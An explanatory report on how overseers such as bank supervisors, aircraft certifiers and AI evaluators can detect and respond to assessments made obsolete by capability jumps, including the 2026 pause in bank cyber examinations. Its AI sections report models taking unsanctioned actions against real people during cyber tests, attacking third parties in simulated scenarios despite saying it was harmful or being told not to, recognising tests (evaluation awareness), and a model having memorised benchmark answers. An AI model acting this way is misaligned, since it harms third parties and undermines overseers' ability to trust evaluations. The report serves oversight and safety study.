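# What oversight bodies should do when a capability jump makes their assessments obsolete

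## How assessments work and how a sudden advance can defeat them

Overseers judge whether an activity or product is safe enough to go ahead. They include bank supervisors, aircraft certifiers, nuclear regulators and the teams that test artificial intelligence (AI) models before release, even when those teams work for the company that built the model. Each overseer relies on an assessment framework, which is the set of tests, questions, thresholds and decision rules it uses to reach a judgement.

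An assessment framework reflects what its writers knew about a technology and its dangers when they wrote it. If the technology changes slowly, the overseer can revise the framework along the way. A capability jump, meaning a sudden rise in what a technology can do, leaves little time for revision. The assessment can then become obsolete, meaning that its tests still produce scores but the scores no longer bear on the decision they are meant to inform.

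### From test to decision

The overseer runs a test, turns the result into a score, compares the score with a threshold and decides accordingly.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, fully examines each bank every 12 to 18 months. Each cycle includes an assessment of the bank's information technology (IT), according to the OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026). Examiners follow set procedures and rate four components of the bank's IT: audit, management, development and acquisition, and support and delivery. They then give the bank a composite rating from 1 (strong performance) to 5 (critical deficiency). The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, says the system is meant to find institutions whose IT needs special supervisory attention, and the regulators' handbook page on the *Uniform Rating System for Information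 Technology* ties the amount of attention directly to the rating. Under the definitions in the Kansas Office of the State Bank Commissioner's *Uniform Rating System for Information Technology (URSIT)*, supervisory action is informal and limited at 2, supervision increases at 3, and the regulator takes formal enforcement action in most cases at 4. For the OCC, formal action can mean a public cease-and-desist order or a fine.

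An AI capability evaluation follows the same order. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report that the US developer published with the model on 1 September, covers two long virology tasks that test whether a model can plan the acquisition of a pathogen from start to finish. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. The model scored 0.58 on a separate set of virology questions with images, where human experts averaged 0.221.

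Anthropic used these scores to help judge whether the model crossed CB-1, a broader threshold in its frontier safety framework (a developer's published rules for testing its models and responding to each level of danger). A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 may cross this threshold, treated it as though it had, and chose safeguards accordingly. Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has filters that block dangerous biology requests. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser filters, and only vetted people and organisations can use it.

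Both chains leave room for judgement. Bank examiners weigh the four components by their relative importance, and Anthropic's 0.80 mark informs the CB-1 judgement without settling it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to this looseness when he reviewed the system card for the next model in the line. He agreed that the model fell short of CB-2, the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, and he thought that Anthropic's method usually produces good decisions. But he wanted to know what higher number would have led Anthropic to the opposite conclusion. His objection is strongest after a jump. When scores rise gradually, evaluators can use their experience with the previous model to judge roughly what the new numbers mean, but after a jump that experience is a poor guide.

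Every step in the chain also depends on an assumption. The score has to reflect the property the overseer cares about, and that property has to predict harm. The threshold has to be near the point where the harm becomes unacceptable. The decision has to come in time to prevent or limit the harm.

### A jump in the subject and a jump in its surroundings

A capability jump can occur in the system being assessed. Regulators face a new kind of system when engineers scale up a reactor until its safety depends on emergency cooling, or when an AI developer trains a much stronger model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reported "a striking leap in scores" on many benchmarks.

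A capability jump can also happen outside the thing being assessed. Mythos Preview was such a jump for banks. In June 2026 the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter to the US Treasury Secretary relaying reports that the model could find and exploit hidden flaws in the software banks run on. A bank with a composite rating of 2 in March could have had the same systems, staff and routines in May, and the same examination would still have produced a 2.

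A capability jump is harder to notice from an assessment when it happens outside the thing being assessed. A stronger AI model shows up in its own test scores, but a bank's rating doesn't reflect stronger attackers until an attack succeeds. A bank supervisor can order a bank to repair its systems but has no authority over when an AI model is released. Because the new threat reaches every bank at once, the ratings may still rank the banks correctly while greatly overstating how safe each one is.

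### Five ways an assessment fails

A test can no longer measure how capable models are once they score near its maximum. Evaluators call this saturation. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which a model has a 50 per cent chance of success. It fits a curve to the model's results on more than a hundred tasks. If the model succeeds at almost all of them, the 50 per cent point falls at lengths where the suite has few or no tasks, so small changes in the data shift the estimate substantially. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

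Sometimes an assessment's scale is adequate but it tests for the wrong hazard. Cyber evaluations measure how much a model could help an attacker. In 2026, incidents during such evaluations exposed a different danger, the models' own conduct. Anthropic cited those incidents in its September system card when it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims that its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Overseers could not have inferred that danger from a high score on the cyber tests, because those tests measure skill.

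An assumption behind the test can become false. The OCC reports that attackers continue to exploit publicly known software flaws, and it lists timely patching among the protections that banks need. Assessing how well a bank patches its software makes sense as long as most attacks use flaws that already have patches. In the same document, the OCC warns that AI can speed up the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. If attackers can easily find unknown flaws, a bank that has installed every available patch may still be exposed, because no patches exist yet for those flaws.

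A subject may recognise a test and behave differently during it, as some diesel cars did when their software detected an official emissions test. In AI models, recognising that they are being tested is called evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A capability jump can introduce this problem into a previously unaffected test, because a weaker model may have been unable to tell the test from ordinary use.

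The last way an assessment can fail is by taking longer than the technology takes to change. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November. At that rate, a bank on a 12-month cycle would see four or five new models between full examinations, and a bank on an 18-month cycle would see about seven. The OCC may examine banks more often than the law requires, but in September 2025 it had about 2,071 examiners of all kinds for 1,010 institutions. AI evaluators work faster but still fall behind. One METR measurement takes at least one to two weeks, and in May 2026 METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had no figure.

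These failures mislead an overseer to different degrees. When a subject saturates a test, the overseer knows that its true capability is at or above the top of the scale. The overseer can also see when a result is late. A false assumption or a subject that recognises the test is more dangerous, because the score still looks normal and may even be reassuring.

### Five responses

An overseer can reasonably keep using the old assessment if the results would not change the decision, or if a long run of comparable results is valuable in itself. In September, for example, Anthropic reported "for completeness" a test that it planned to retire, which measured whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past gene synthesis companies' screening. The test's scoring could reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would never yield a functioning virus. Continuing to run such a test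 does little harm if the overseer gives the result no weight, but it becomes dangerous if an outdated result is still enough to win approval.

Or the overseer can supplement its assessment with new tests or questions. As cyberattacks changed, the OCC introduced a new set of cybersecurity examination procedures in 2023 and kept the IT rating in place. A supplement is quick and preserves what works, but it may not last. METR had enlarged its set of tasks to keep up with stronger models, but in its progress report for February 2026 it already described the larger set as "nearly saturated" (METR, 2026).

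A third possibility is an examination pause, in which the overseer stops some of its own testing or inspection while the activity it oversees continues. *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Federal Reserve and the OCC paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks after Mythos.

An activity pause stops the assessed activity itself. For example, an aviation authority grounds an aircraft type, a regulator stops issuing licences, or a developer holds back a model.

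Finally, an overseer can declare the new technology outside the framework. US bank regulators did so in April 2026, when they revised their guidance on how banks should manage the risks of mathematical models, such as those used for credit scoring. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, as "novel and rapidly evolving". The bulletin also withdraws the 2011 guidance, so these tools fall under neither text, and the agencies plan to issue a request for information about them. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by a company in the field, notes that the sentence after the exclusion leaves each bank's own risk management to determine suitable controls. Such an exclusion avoids applying a test that does not fit, but it leaves the organisations under oversight to judge their own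 controls until a new framework arrives.

### Why the two kinds of pause have opposite effects

News reports and officials use the word "pause" for both an activity pause, which by itself lowers risk, and an examination pause, which by itself raises it. The expected harm from an activity depends on how much of it goes on and how likely each part of it is to go wrong. An activity pause stops all or nearly all of the activity. Grounded aircraft cannot crash, for example, even if the overseer knows no more about their safety than before. An examination pause leaves the amount of activity unchanged and reduces the overseer's knowledge of how likely it is to go wrong.

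Pausing an examination can still be the right choice. Examinations take up bank staff's time, and Noonan and colleagues reported that the regulators wanted to give banks time to strengthen their systems. A pause makes sense only if the examination is obsolete, so that stopping it loses little information, and if staff use the freed hours for repairs that reduce the danger. But an IT examination covers more than exposure to newly found flaws. It also checks whether managers notice and correct weaknesses, which a bank facing a new threat needs them to do. An overseer that stops the whole examination because one part has failed loses that information too.

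An activity pause has a different weakness, which is the disruption it causes. The OCC supervises banks that hold $16.7 trillion in assets, 67 per cent of the total for all US banks, and no supervisor could close them for months while it rewrote its procedures. A pause is also a poor response to a capability jump outside the banks, because attackers would still have their new tools when the banks reopened.

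An airline with grounded aircraft loses money every day, so it has good reason to press for a new assessment, whereas a bank whose examination has been paused has no reason to ask for it to resume. Both kinds of pause need an exit condition, set at the start, that states what must be true for the pause to end. An examination pause needs one more because so few people have an interest in ending it.

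### The order of the work

An overseer that suspects a capability jump has made its assessment obsolete should first show that the assessment has failed, and for which decisions, because a pause based on suspicion alone may discard tests that still work. It can then decide whether to pause the examination, the activity, or neither. The experience of overseers who have paused either one is the best guide to the drawbacks. Whatever continues in the meantime needs interim controls, which are temporary limits or duties that keep risk down while the overseer rebuilds the assessment. These controls should also have exit conditions.

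While those controls are in place, the overseer builds a replacement test, checks that it measures what the old one missed, and adopts it. The new test will also become obsolete, so the overseer has to estimate how long it will last and write a revision date or trigger into the law or safety framework that relies on it.

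## Showing that an assessment no longer works

Every kind of assessment is sometimes wrong. Examiners sometimes give a good rating to a bank that later gets into trouble, and evaluators sometimes miss something that a model can do. An assessment has failed only when its results no longer separate dangerous subjects from safe ones well enough to affect the decision.

Suppose a test passes 95 per cent of safe products and 20 per cent of dangerous ones, and the overseer initially thinks a product is as likely to be dangerous as safe. A pass raises the probability that the product is safe from 50 to about 83 per cent, so the test is worth running. Now suppose the technology advances until the same test passes 90 per cent of dangerous products. A pass then raises the probability from 50 to only 51 per cent. To show that a test has declined this far, an overseer needs to know what scores dangerous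 products would get. It rarely has many of them to test, so it has to rely on indirect signs, such as scores close to the maximum or accidents that should almost never happen.

### Scores near the maximum

Saturation is the easiest sign to see. If a model passes all 30 tasks in a test, an evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that it succeeds on at least about 90 per cent of tasks like those, because a model with a lower success rate would pass all 30 less than one time in twenty. But the result sets no upper limit on what the model can do.

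If the ability to do these 30 tasks is enough to make a model dangerous, the overseer should still conclude from a perfect score that the model is dangerous. But the test becomes useless when a developer has to show that its model cannot do something harder. Anthropic reached this point with its tests of whether AI can automate research and development (R&D). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog post, notes that the company's best task-based tests in this area have saturated, and that Anthropic kept its risk rating at "low" with noticeably less confidence.

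Scores can also stall well below 100 per cent, which is harder to interpret. SWE-bench Verified, a test that OpenAI published in August 2024, consists of 500 software problems from public Python projects. A model writes a fix without seeing the tests that will check it. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. Either the models were barely improving or the test could no longer measure their improvement.

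OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the problems. Some tests rejected working fixes because they required a particular detail, such as a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for features that the description didn't specify.

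That percentage comes to 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the whole test. If no model could solve these fairly, the highest legitimate score was about 84 per cent, only three points above the best result. The maximum may have been lower, since OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed.

The audit also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included details from release notes that revealed what the hidden test required. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points of its score, slightly more than the six-month gain, although earlier models may have solved some of them too. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the test, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems.

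Faulty tests lowered scores and leaked answers raised them, so a score could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The audit is much better evidence of failure than the flattening scores were, because engineers examined individual problems and identified what was wrong with them.

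### When failing a test stops being reassuring

Many safety decisions depend on a rule-out, which is evidence that a dangerous capability is absent or below a stated threshold. This evidence is usually that a model attempted a dangerous task many times and never succeeded.

If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest success rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence. For large n, this rate is close to 3/n. The same calculation with successes and failures swapped gives the lowest plausible rate after a run of successes.

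| Independent attempts | If all fail, the true success rate could be as high as | If all succeed, it could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 95.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99.0% |

After sixty failures and no successes, the true success rate could therefore still be as high as about 5 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who made 14 attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the upper limit to one in a thousand, an evaluator needs about 3,000 failures and no successes.

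Real tests usually give weaker evidence than this, because the attempts are not fully independent. An evaluator may get 60 attempts by running six tasks ten times each. If a model that fails a task once nearly always fails it again, the evaluator learns little more than they would from six attempts, and the upper limit is closer to 39 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the attempts resemble a real attacker's. If attackers have better tools or more time, the limit does not apply to them.

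An overseer can no longer rule out a danger when these limits become too loose for the decision, or when the model begins to succeed, though the danger may still be absent. Anthropic's risk reports went through such a change in 2026. In February, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating R&D was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

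Six months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models that Anthropic had as of 15 July. METR had access to extensive non-public data this time, and it agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could still defend its judgement that the catastrophic risk was low, but the evidence no longer showed that the models were clearly below that threshold.

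### Accidents that should almost never happen

An accident is strong evidence against an assessment if somebody wrote down beforehand how often to expect that kind of accident. Boeing wrote down such an estimate for the batteries of its 787.

Boeing expected the 787 to be the first large passenger aircraft with permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, decided its battery rules didn't cover the new technology well enough and added nine special requirements. In its safety assessment, Boeing estimated that a battery cell would vent, releasing smoke or gas, about once in 10 million flight hours.

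On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a parked Japan Airlines 787 in Boston. On 16 January a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways flight, which made an emergency landing. The 787 fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours in total, according to *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents.

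At Boeing's rate, the expected number of failures in 52,000 hours was 0.0052. For rare, independent events with an expected number λ, the Poisson formula gives the chance of two or more as 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ), which is about 1 in 74,000 here.

Some of the inputs to this calculation are open to doubt. Boeing's rate may have applied to each battery separately. A 787 carries two of this model, which would double the expected number of failures and raise the chance to about 1 in 18,600. AVweb's *Battery Short Circuit Led To 787 Fire* puts the two failures within the first 100,000 hours, a less precise figure than the NTSB's. With both changes, the chance is still only about 1 in 5,000. Two failures in 52,000 hours also imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a true rate of at least one in about 146,000 hours, nearly 70 times what Boeing predicted.

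Boeing's estimate relied on about 14,000 industrial cells from the same manufacturer, GS Yuasa, none of which had failed. The sample may well have been large enough, since the 3/n rule would have supported Boeing's rate for an eight-cell battery if each cell had run for two years. But GS Yuasa's analysis didn't examine whether the industrial cells worked under conditions similar to those in an aircraft, and a record without failures is useful only to the extent that the things in it match the thing being assessed.

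Boeing had much less evidence that a failure would stay within one cell. In 2006 GS Yuasa drove a nail through a single cell of a preproduction battery. The cell vented smoke, and the neighbouring cells grew hotter but did not vent. From this test and the industrial record, Boeing concluded that a short circuit inside one cell would not spread. One such result is compatible with failures spreading up to 95 per cent of the time. In Boston the overheating spread through all eight cells.

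Boeing had also identified overcharging as the only known way for a battery to vent with fire, but the NTSB found that the Boston battery had not overcharged. The failure began with a short circuit inside a cell. This undermines the assessment even more than the odds do, because two early failures could in principle be very bad luck, but luck doesn't explain a fire that started in a way the analysis had excluded. FlightGlobal reported that the NTSB, in its finding on the probable cause, faulted both Boeing's design requirements and the FAA's failure to notice the deficiency during certification.

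The FAA announced a review of the aircraft's critical systems four days after the Boston fire, and grounded the US fleet on 16 January, after the second failure. In April it approved a modified battery with better insulation between cells, a sealed steel enclosure and a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. Airlines could fly their 787s again once they had installed it. Investigators never determined exactly what caused the short circuit in Boston, so the modifications had to protect the aircraft even if another cell failed.

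AI evaluators have also had accidents, but they have less to compare them against. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running cybersecurity challenges with internet access. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted this way in nine of its 43 runs.

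AISI said that its testers had not anticipated the extent and severity of this conduct. That is a reason to doubt the assumptions behind the tests, but without a predicted rate, an overseer cannot calculate the odds of such conduct as it can for the 787. Evaluators could fix this with little effort by recording, before each round of tests, how often they expect a model to step outside its task.

### Results that change when the subject recognises the test

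After the incident, AISI tried to find out how common such behaviour was. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated scenarios in which a model works on a cybersecurity challenge and can choose to attack uninvolved third parties. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to a third party in 60 per cent of runs. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3 per cent and 0 per cent of runs respectively.

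The researchers could not tell how much of this large apparent improvement came from better alignment (keeping to what developers intend) and how much from better recognition of the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The absence of attacks by a model that recognises the test may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and more runs of the same test would not help.

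Recognition can also bias a result in the other direction. A model that treats its surroundings as simulated may attack because it treats the attack as harmless. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of runs, and in 89 per cent its reasoning described the results from its tools as fabricated. It might behave better on the real internet than the score suggests, although the attacks were outside its instructions either way. In separate experiments that replayed the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues left out GPT-6 Astra's results because they could not be confident what those results meant.

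Evaluators can check whether a model recognised a test by reading its written reasoning or by asking it afterwards what the test was for. The two methods can give very different results. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the purpose of the task, it identified an alignment test 45 per cent of the time, but it had raised the idea unprompted in only 2 per cent of runs. The question may have suggested the answer, so the true figure could lie anywhere between 2 and 45 per cent.

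The replay experiments also exposed a problem for overseers that rely on questionnaires. The researchers edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. But even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked despite saying that an attack would harm real people, although the size of this gap between answers and behavior depended partly on how the researchers worded the question.

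A reassuring result may also have a cause that disappears in the next model. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in the 100 scenarios, but it gave practical obstacles as its main reason for stopping, ahead of harm or the limits of its task. The delivery rate rose to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Greater skill at getting past obstacles may explain part of the rise, though the high rate at which Astra called its tool results fabricated makes the comparison uncertain. An overseer could have found a warning in GPT-5.5's stated reasons for stopping, but not in its score alone.

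METR had already asked Anthropic for deeper work on evaluation awareness in March, when its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. By October its doubts were broader. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

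This doubt matters more than the agreement because a rating of "low" gives an overseer almost no new information if Anthropic's methods would produce it whether the risk was low or high. A judgement that depends on limited capability also no longer holds after the next capability jump. METR called its review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR says it did not change any of its conclusions during the publication process.

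The difficulty is partly scientific. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. When a company reports good results on alignment tests, outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the model safer or taught it to do well on the tests.

### False alarms and late alarms

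An overseer can misjudge this evidence and either declare that a working assessment has failed or keep trusting one that no longer works.

An overseer that watches many estimates at once is likely to see false alarms. If a certifier tracks 1,000 aircraft components, each with the 787 battery's predicted failure rate and flying hours, about five will fail at least once by chance even if every prediction is correct. Grounding the aircraft after any of these failures would be a mistake. But the expected number of components that fail twice is only 0.013, so a second failure of the same component points to a bad estimate, even when the certifier is tracking this many. The FAA's response in 2013 fits this reasoning well. It reviewed the 787 after one battery failure and grounded it after two.

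An overseer can recognise a false alarm when better evidence supports the original assessment. That evidence may never arrive if the overseer has stopped the activity, because grounded aircraft add nothing to the safety record. An alarm can also be justified for only one part of what was assessed. In March 2014 a joint team from the FAA and Boeing concluded that the 787 was soundly designed and met its intended level of safety. The team was judging its own organisations' work, which weakens the finding, but no comparable run of accidents suggested a fault in the rest of the aircraft.

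Evidence that an alarm came late usually turns up in old records. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. In August the company found a fourth incident there, dating from January, so the evidence had been in its files for about seven months. Anthropic then extended the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

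The blog post on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes another long delay, an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier, which is a program that screens for dangerous use. Anthropic disclosed the gap and had to conclude that past chemical and biological risk was higher than it had thought. METR's finding on the early warning threshold may also have come late, since it appeared in November and concerned models that Anthropic already had in July.

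How much evidence an overseer should demand depends on how much harm a late alarm would do compared with a false one. If a late alarm would do 20 times as much harm, the overseer should act once it thinks there is about a 5 per cent chance that the assessment has failed. The ratio is different for every action. Starting an audit needlessly does little harm, so flattening scores were reason enough for OpenAI to start one. Grounding a fleet needlessly does much more harm, so an aviation authority needs stronger evidence.

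## The 2026 pause in bank cyber examinations

In the spring of 2026, US bank supervisors had to decide whether their cyber examinations were still worth running. About six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, news outlets reported that supervisors were pausing some examinations of the largest banks.

### From the announcement to the pause

Anthropic announced the model in early April and limited who could use it, warning that it could help attackers. The Next Web's *US regulators pause bank cyber exams* reports that, in Anthropic's tests, the model found thousands of zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's makers) across every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave a few companies, including JPMorgan Chase, early access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could test their own defences.

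That same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), summoned the heads of the largest banks to the Treasury. The chief executives of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Bank of America and Wells Fargo attended. Some bank executives had been alarmed at how fast Mythos found weaknesses in code. Noonan and colleagues reported that after several weeks of testing, part of the panic had given way to "a long to-do list". Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan, said in May that he thought hundreds of people at the bank were doing this work full time.

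Michelle Bowman, the Fed's Vice Chair for Supervision, discussed Mythos at a government roundtable on 27 April. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026), she promised that the Fed would keep considering how to supervise banks as such tools appeared, and acknowledged that banks of all sizes were worried about getting access to the model. She mentioned no change to examinations. A pause in some Fed and OCC examinations was reported on 20 May.

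### Scope, reasons and sources

Sources gave Bloomberg two main reasons for the pause: banks needed time to strengthen their systems, and both banks and regulators were still learning what the new models could do. The OCC was running its own trial of Mythos. Examiners continued to work with the banks on cyber issues, and the sources said the delay did not mean less oversight.

Bloomberg did not name any of these people. The OCC declined to comment, and the Fed had no immediate comment. The Next Web retold the story without adding a source for the pause. It presented Bowman's remarks as a defence of the pause, although she had spoken more than three weeks before Bloomberg's report. The OCC's annual cybersecurity report to Congress, issued in June, covers its IT examinations at length but does not mention a pause.

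The account is still believable. It was bylined by four reporters, and European banks asked their own supervisor for similar relief within a week. But it leaves out details outsiders need to judge the decision, such as how many banks and which examinations it covered. Besides its regular IT assessments, the OCC takes part in joint cyber reviews of the largest banks with the Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The regulators would still have up-to-date IT ratings if they postponed only some joint reviews, but they would be relying on ratings from before Mythos if they postponed the IT assessments.

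The law sets a maximum length for the examination cycle, which limits how long the OCC can wait. The OCC can therefore move a very large bank's examination within its cycle but cannot skip the cycle. The OCC mentions no such deadline for the joint reviews. The 18-month cycle is for smaller banks, and as many as 188 community banks could qualify for it under a change that Sanneh (2026) reported in September in *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*.

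Nobody reported an end date for the pause. The Next Web wrote that regulators wanted to understand first-hand what Mythos could do before they resumed. That would be a reasonable condition for ending the pause, but The Next Web did not attribute the claim to any official. The agencies may have set a date privately, as the OCC did in October 2025 when it halted all its fair lending examinations, which check whether banks discriminate between borrowers. The internal email ordering that halt deferred the examinations through 31 January, and outsiders know the date only because a reporter obtained the email for Bloomberg Law's *OCC Pauses Fair Lending Exams Even as It Probes ‘Debanking’* (2025).

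### The argument from specialists' time

The best reason for the pause is that the people who patch a bank's systems are often the same people who answer its examiners. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a lobby group for banks, made this argument in *Frontier AI* (2026), a letter of 26 May to the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks. AFME wrote that inspections and similar exercises "compete directly for specialist time and attention". It argued that postponing them would free specialists immediately and do little harm to the regulator's aims.

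How much a bank gains from the pause depends on which specialists it frees. If a bank has 300 people working on flaws and an examination would occupy ten of them for two months, pausing it adds only about 3 per cent to the bank's capacity during those months. But if those ten must approve every urgent change to the bank's systems, everyone else may be waiting for them, and the gain could be much larger. Neither the regulators nor the banks published figures on this.

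A bank in the middle of a large repair effort is also hard to examine well. An examiner who spends six weeks reviewing its systems may describe software the bank has since replaced. The regulators were still learning too, so their procedures might have missed what mattered most.

The relief went to the largest banks. They have the most staff, but several of them also had access to Mythos and so had newly discovered flaws to fix. An examination would have interrupted less urgent work at a small bank without access. But that bank would be just as exposed once attackers had similar tools, and the pause did not help it.

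The argument also weakens with time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that defenders had six to 12 months before rival developers matched Mythos. Counting from May, that period would end between November 2026 and May 2027. Giving banks an uninterrupted start makes sense, but towards the end of the period supervisors need to know which banks have finished their repairs. If each new model finds another batch of flaws, specialists will always have more urgent work than answering examiners, so without a time limit the same argument could justify a permanent pause.

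### The ECB's answer to a similar request

AFME's letter followed a meeting on 12 May at which the ECB offered to consider short-term relief. AFME asked the ECB to delay on-site inspections and threat-led penetration tests, in which hired specialists attack a bank's live systems as real attackers would. It also asked the ECB to cancel that year's IT risk questionnaire, and said supervisors should tolerate more service downtime so that banks could install patches.

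AFME wanted the ECB to communicate the new approach to banks directly, because a public announcement "could inadvertently undermine confidence in the financial system". The worry has some basis, since news of a pause in examinations could unsettle depositors and might also interest attackers.

On 7 July Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the banks the ECB directly supervises, and the ECB published the letter. *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026) postponed the questionnaire's deadline from September 2026 to February 2027. Buch offered to consider changes to inspections case by case. She did not mention penetration tests, but she wrote that the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, the basis for those tests, remained "highly relevant and valid".

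Buch also required each bank to submit an action plan by 31 October covering faster patching, better monitoring and checks on suppliers, as well as longer-term work such as replacing outdated systems. She told banks to address without delay any open findings in those areas from earlier inspections and the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test. The ECB might relax the schedule for older findings outside those areas if they took up a lot of IT risk staff's time.

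This is a sensible way to divide scarce specialist time. An open finding is a known weakness that faster attackers make more dangerous, so postponing the repair would be a poor way to save time. A questionnaire that banks fill in during a large repair effort will soon be out of date, so postponing it does little harm. But banks may have saved little work, because they had to write an action plan within weeks of the questionnaire's old deadline. Some may have ended up with more paperwork than before.

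Buch described the change as "a long-term shift" and not a temporary phenomenon or a risk from any single tool. The ECB's relief is consistent with that view, since it postponed one task to a fixed date and left the rest of supervision in place. Because the letter is public, anyone can ask in February whether the ECB collected the questionnaire.

In Britain, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury had issued a joint statement on 15 May. They told financial firms to make sure their boards understood the risks from the most advanced AI, fix more flaws and fix them faster, manage the risk from suppliers, and prepare to recover quickly from an attack. The summary by Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a law firm's blog, mentions no relief from examinations and no deadlines.

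As of 29 May, US regulators had set no formal expectations for how banks should respond, according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026).

| | Fed and OCC | ECB | UK authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of relief | Some cyber examinations of the largest banks | One questionnaire, with other relief case by case | None announced |
| Substitute | Continued contact with examiners, and the OCC's own trial of Mythos | Action plans by 31 October and prompt repair of known weaknesses | Published expectations for firms |
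| End date | None made public | February 2027 for the questionnaire | Not applicable |
| Publicity | Unnamed sources in a news report | Published letter | Published statement |

### AI outside the model-risk guidance

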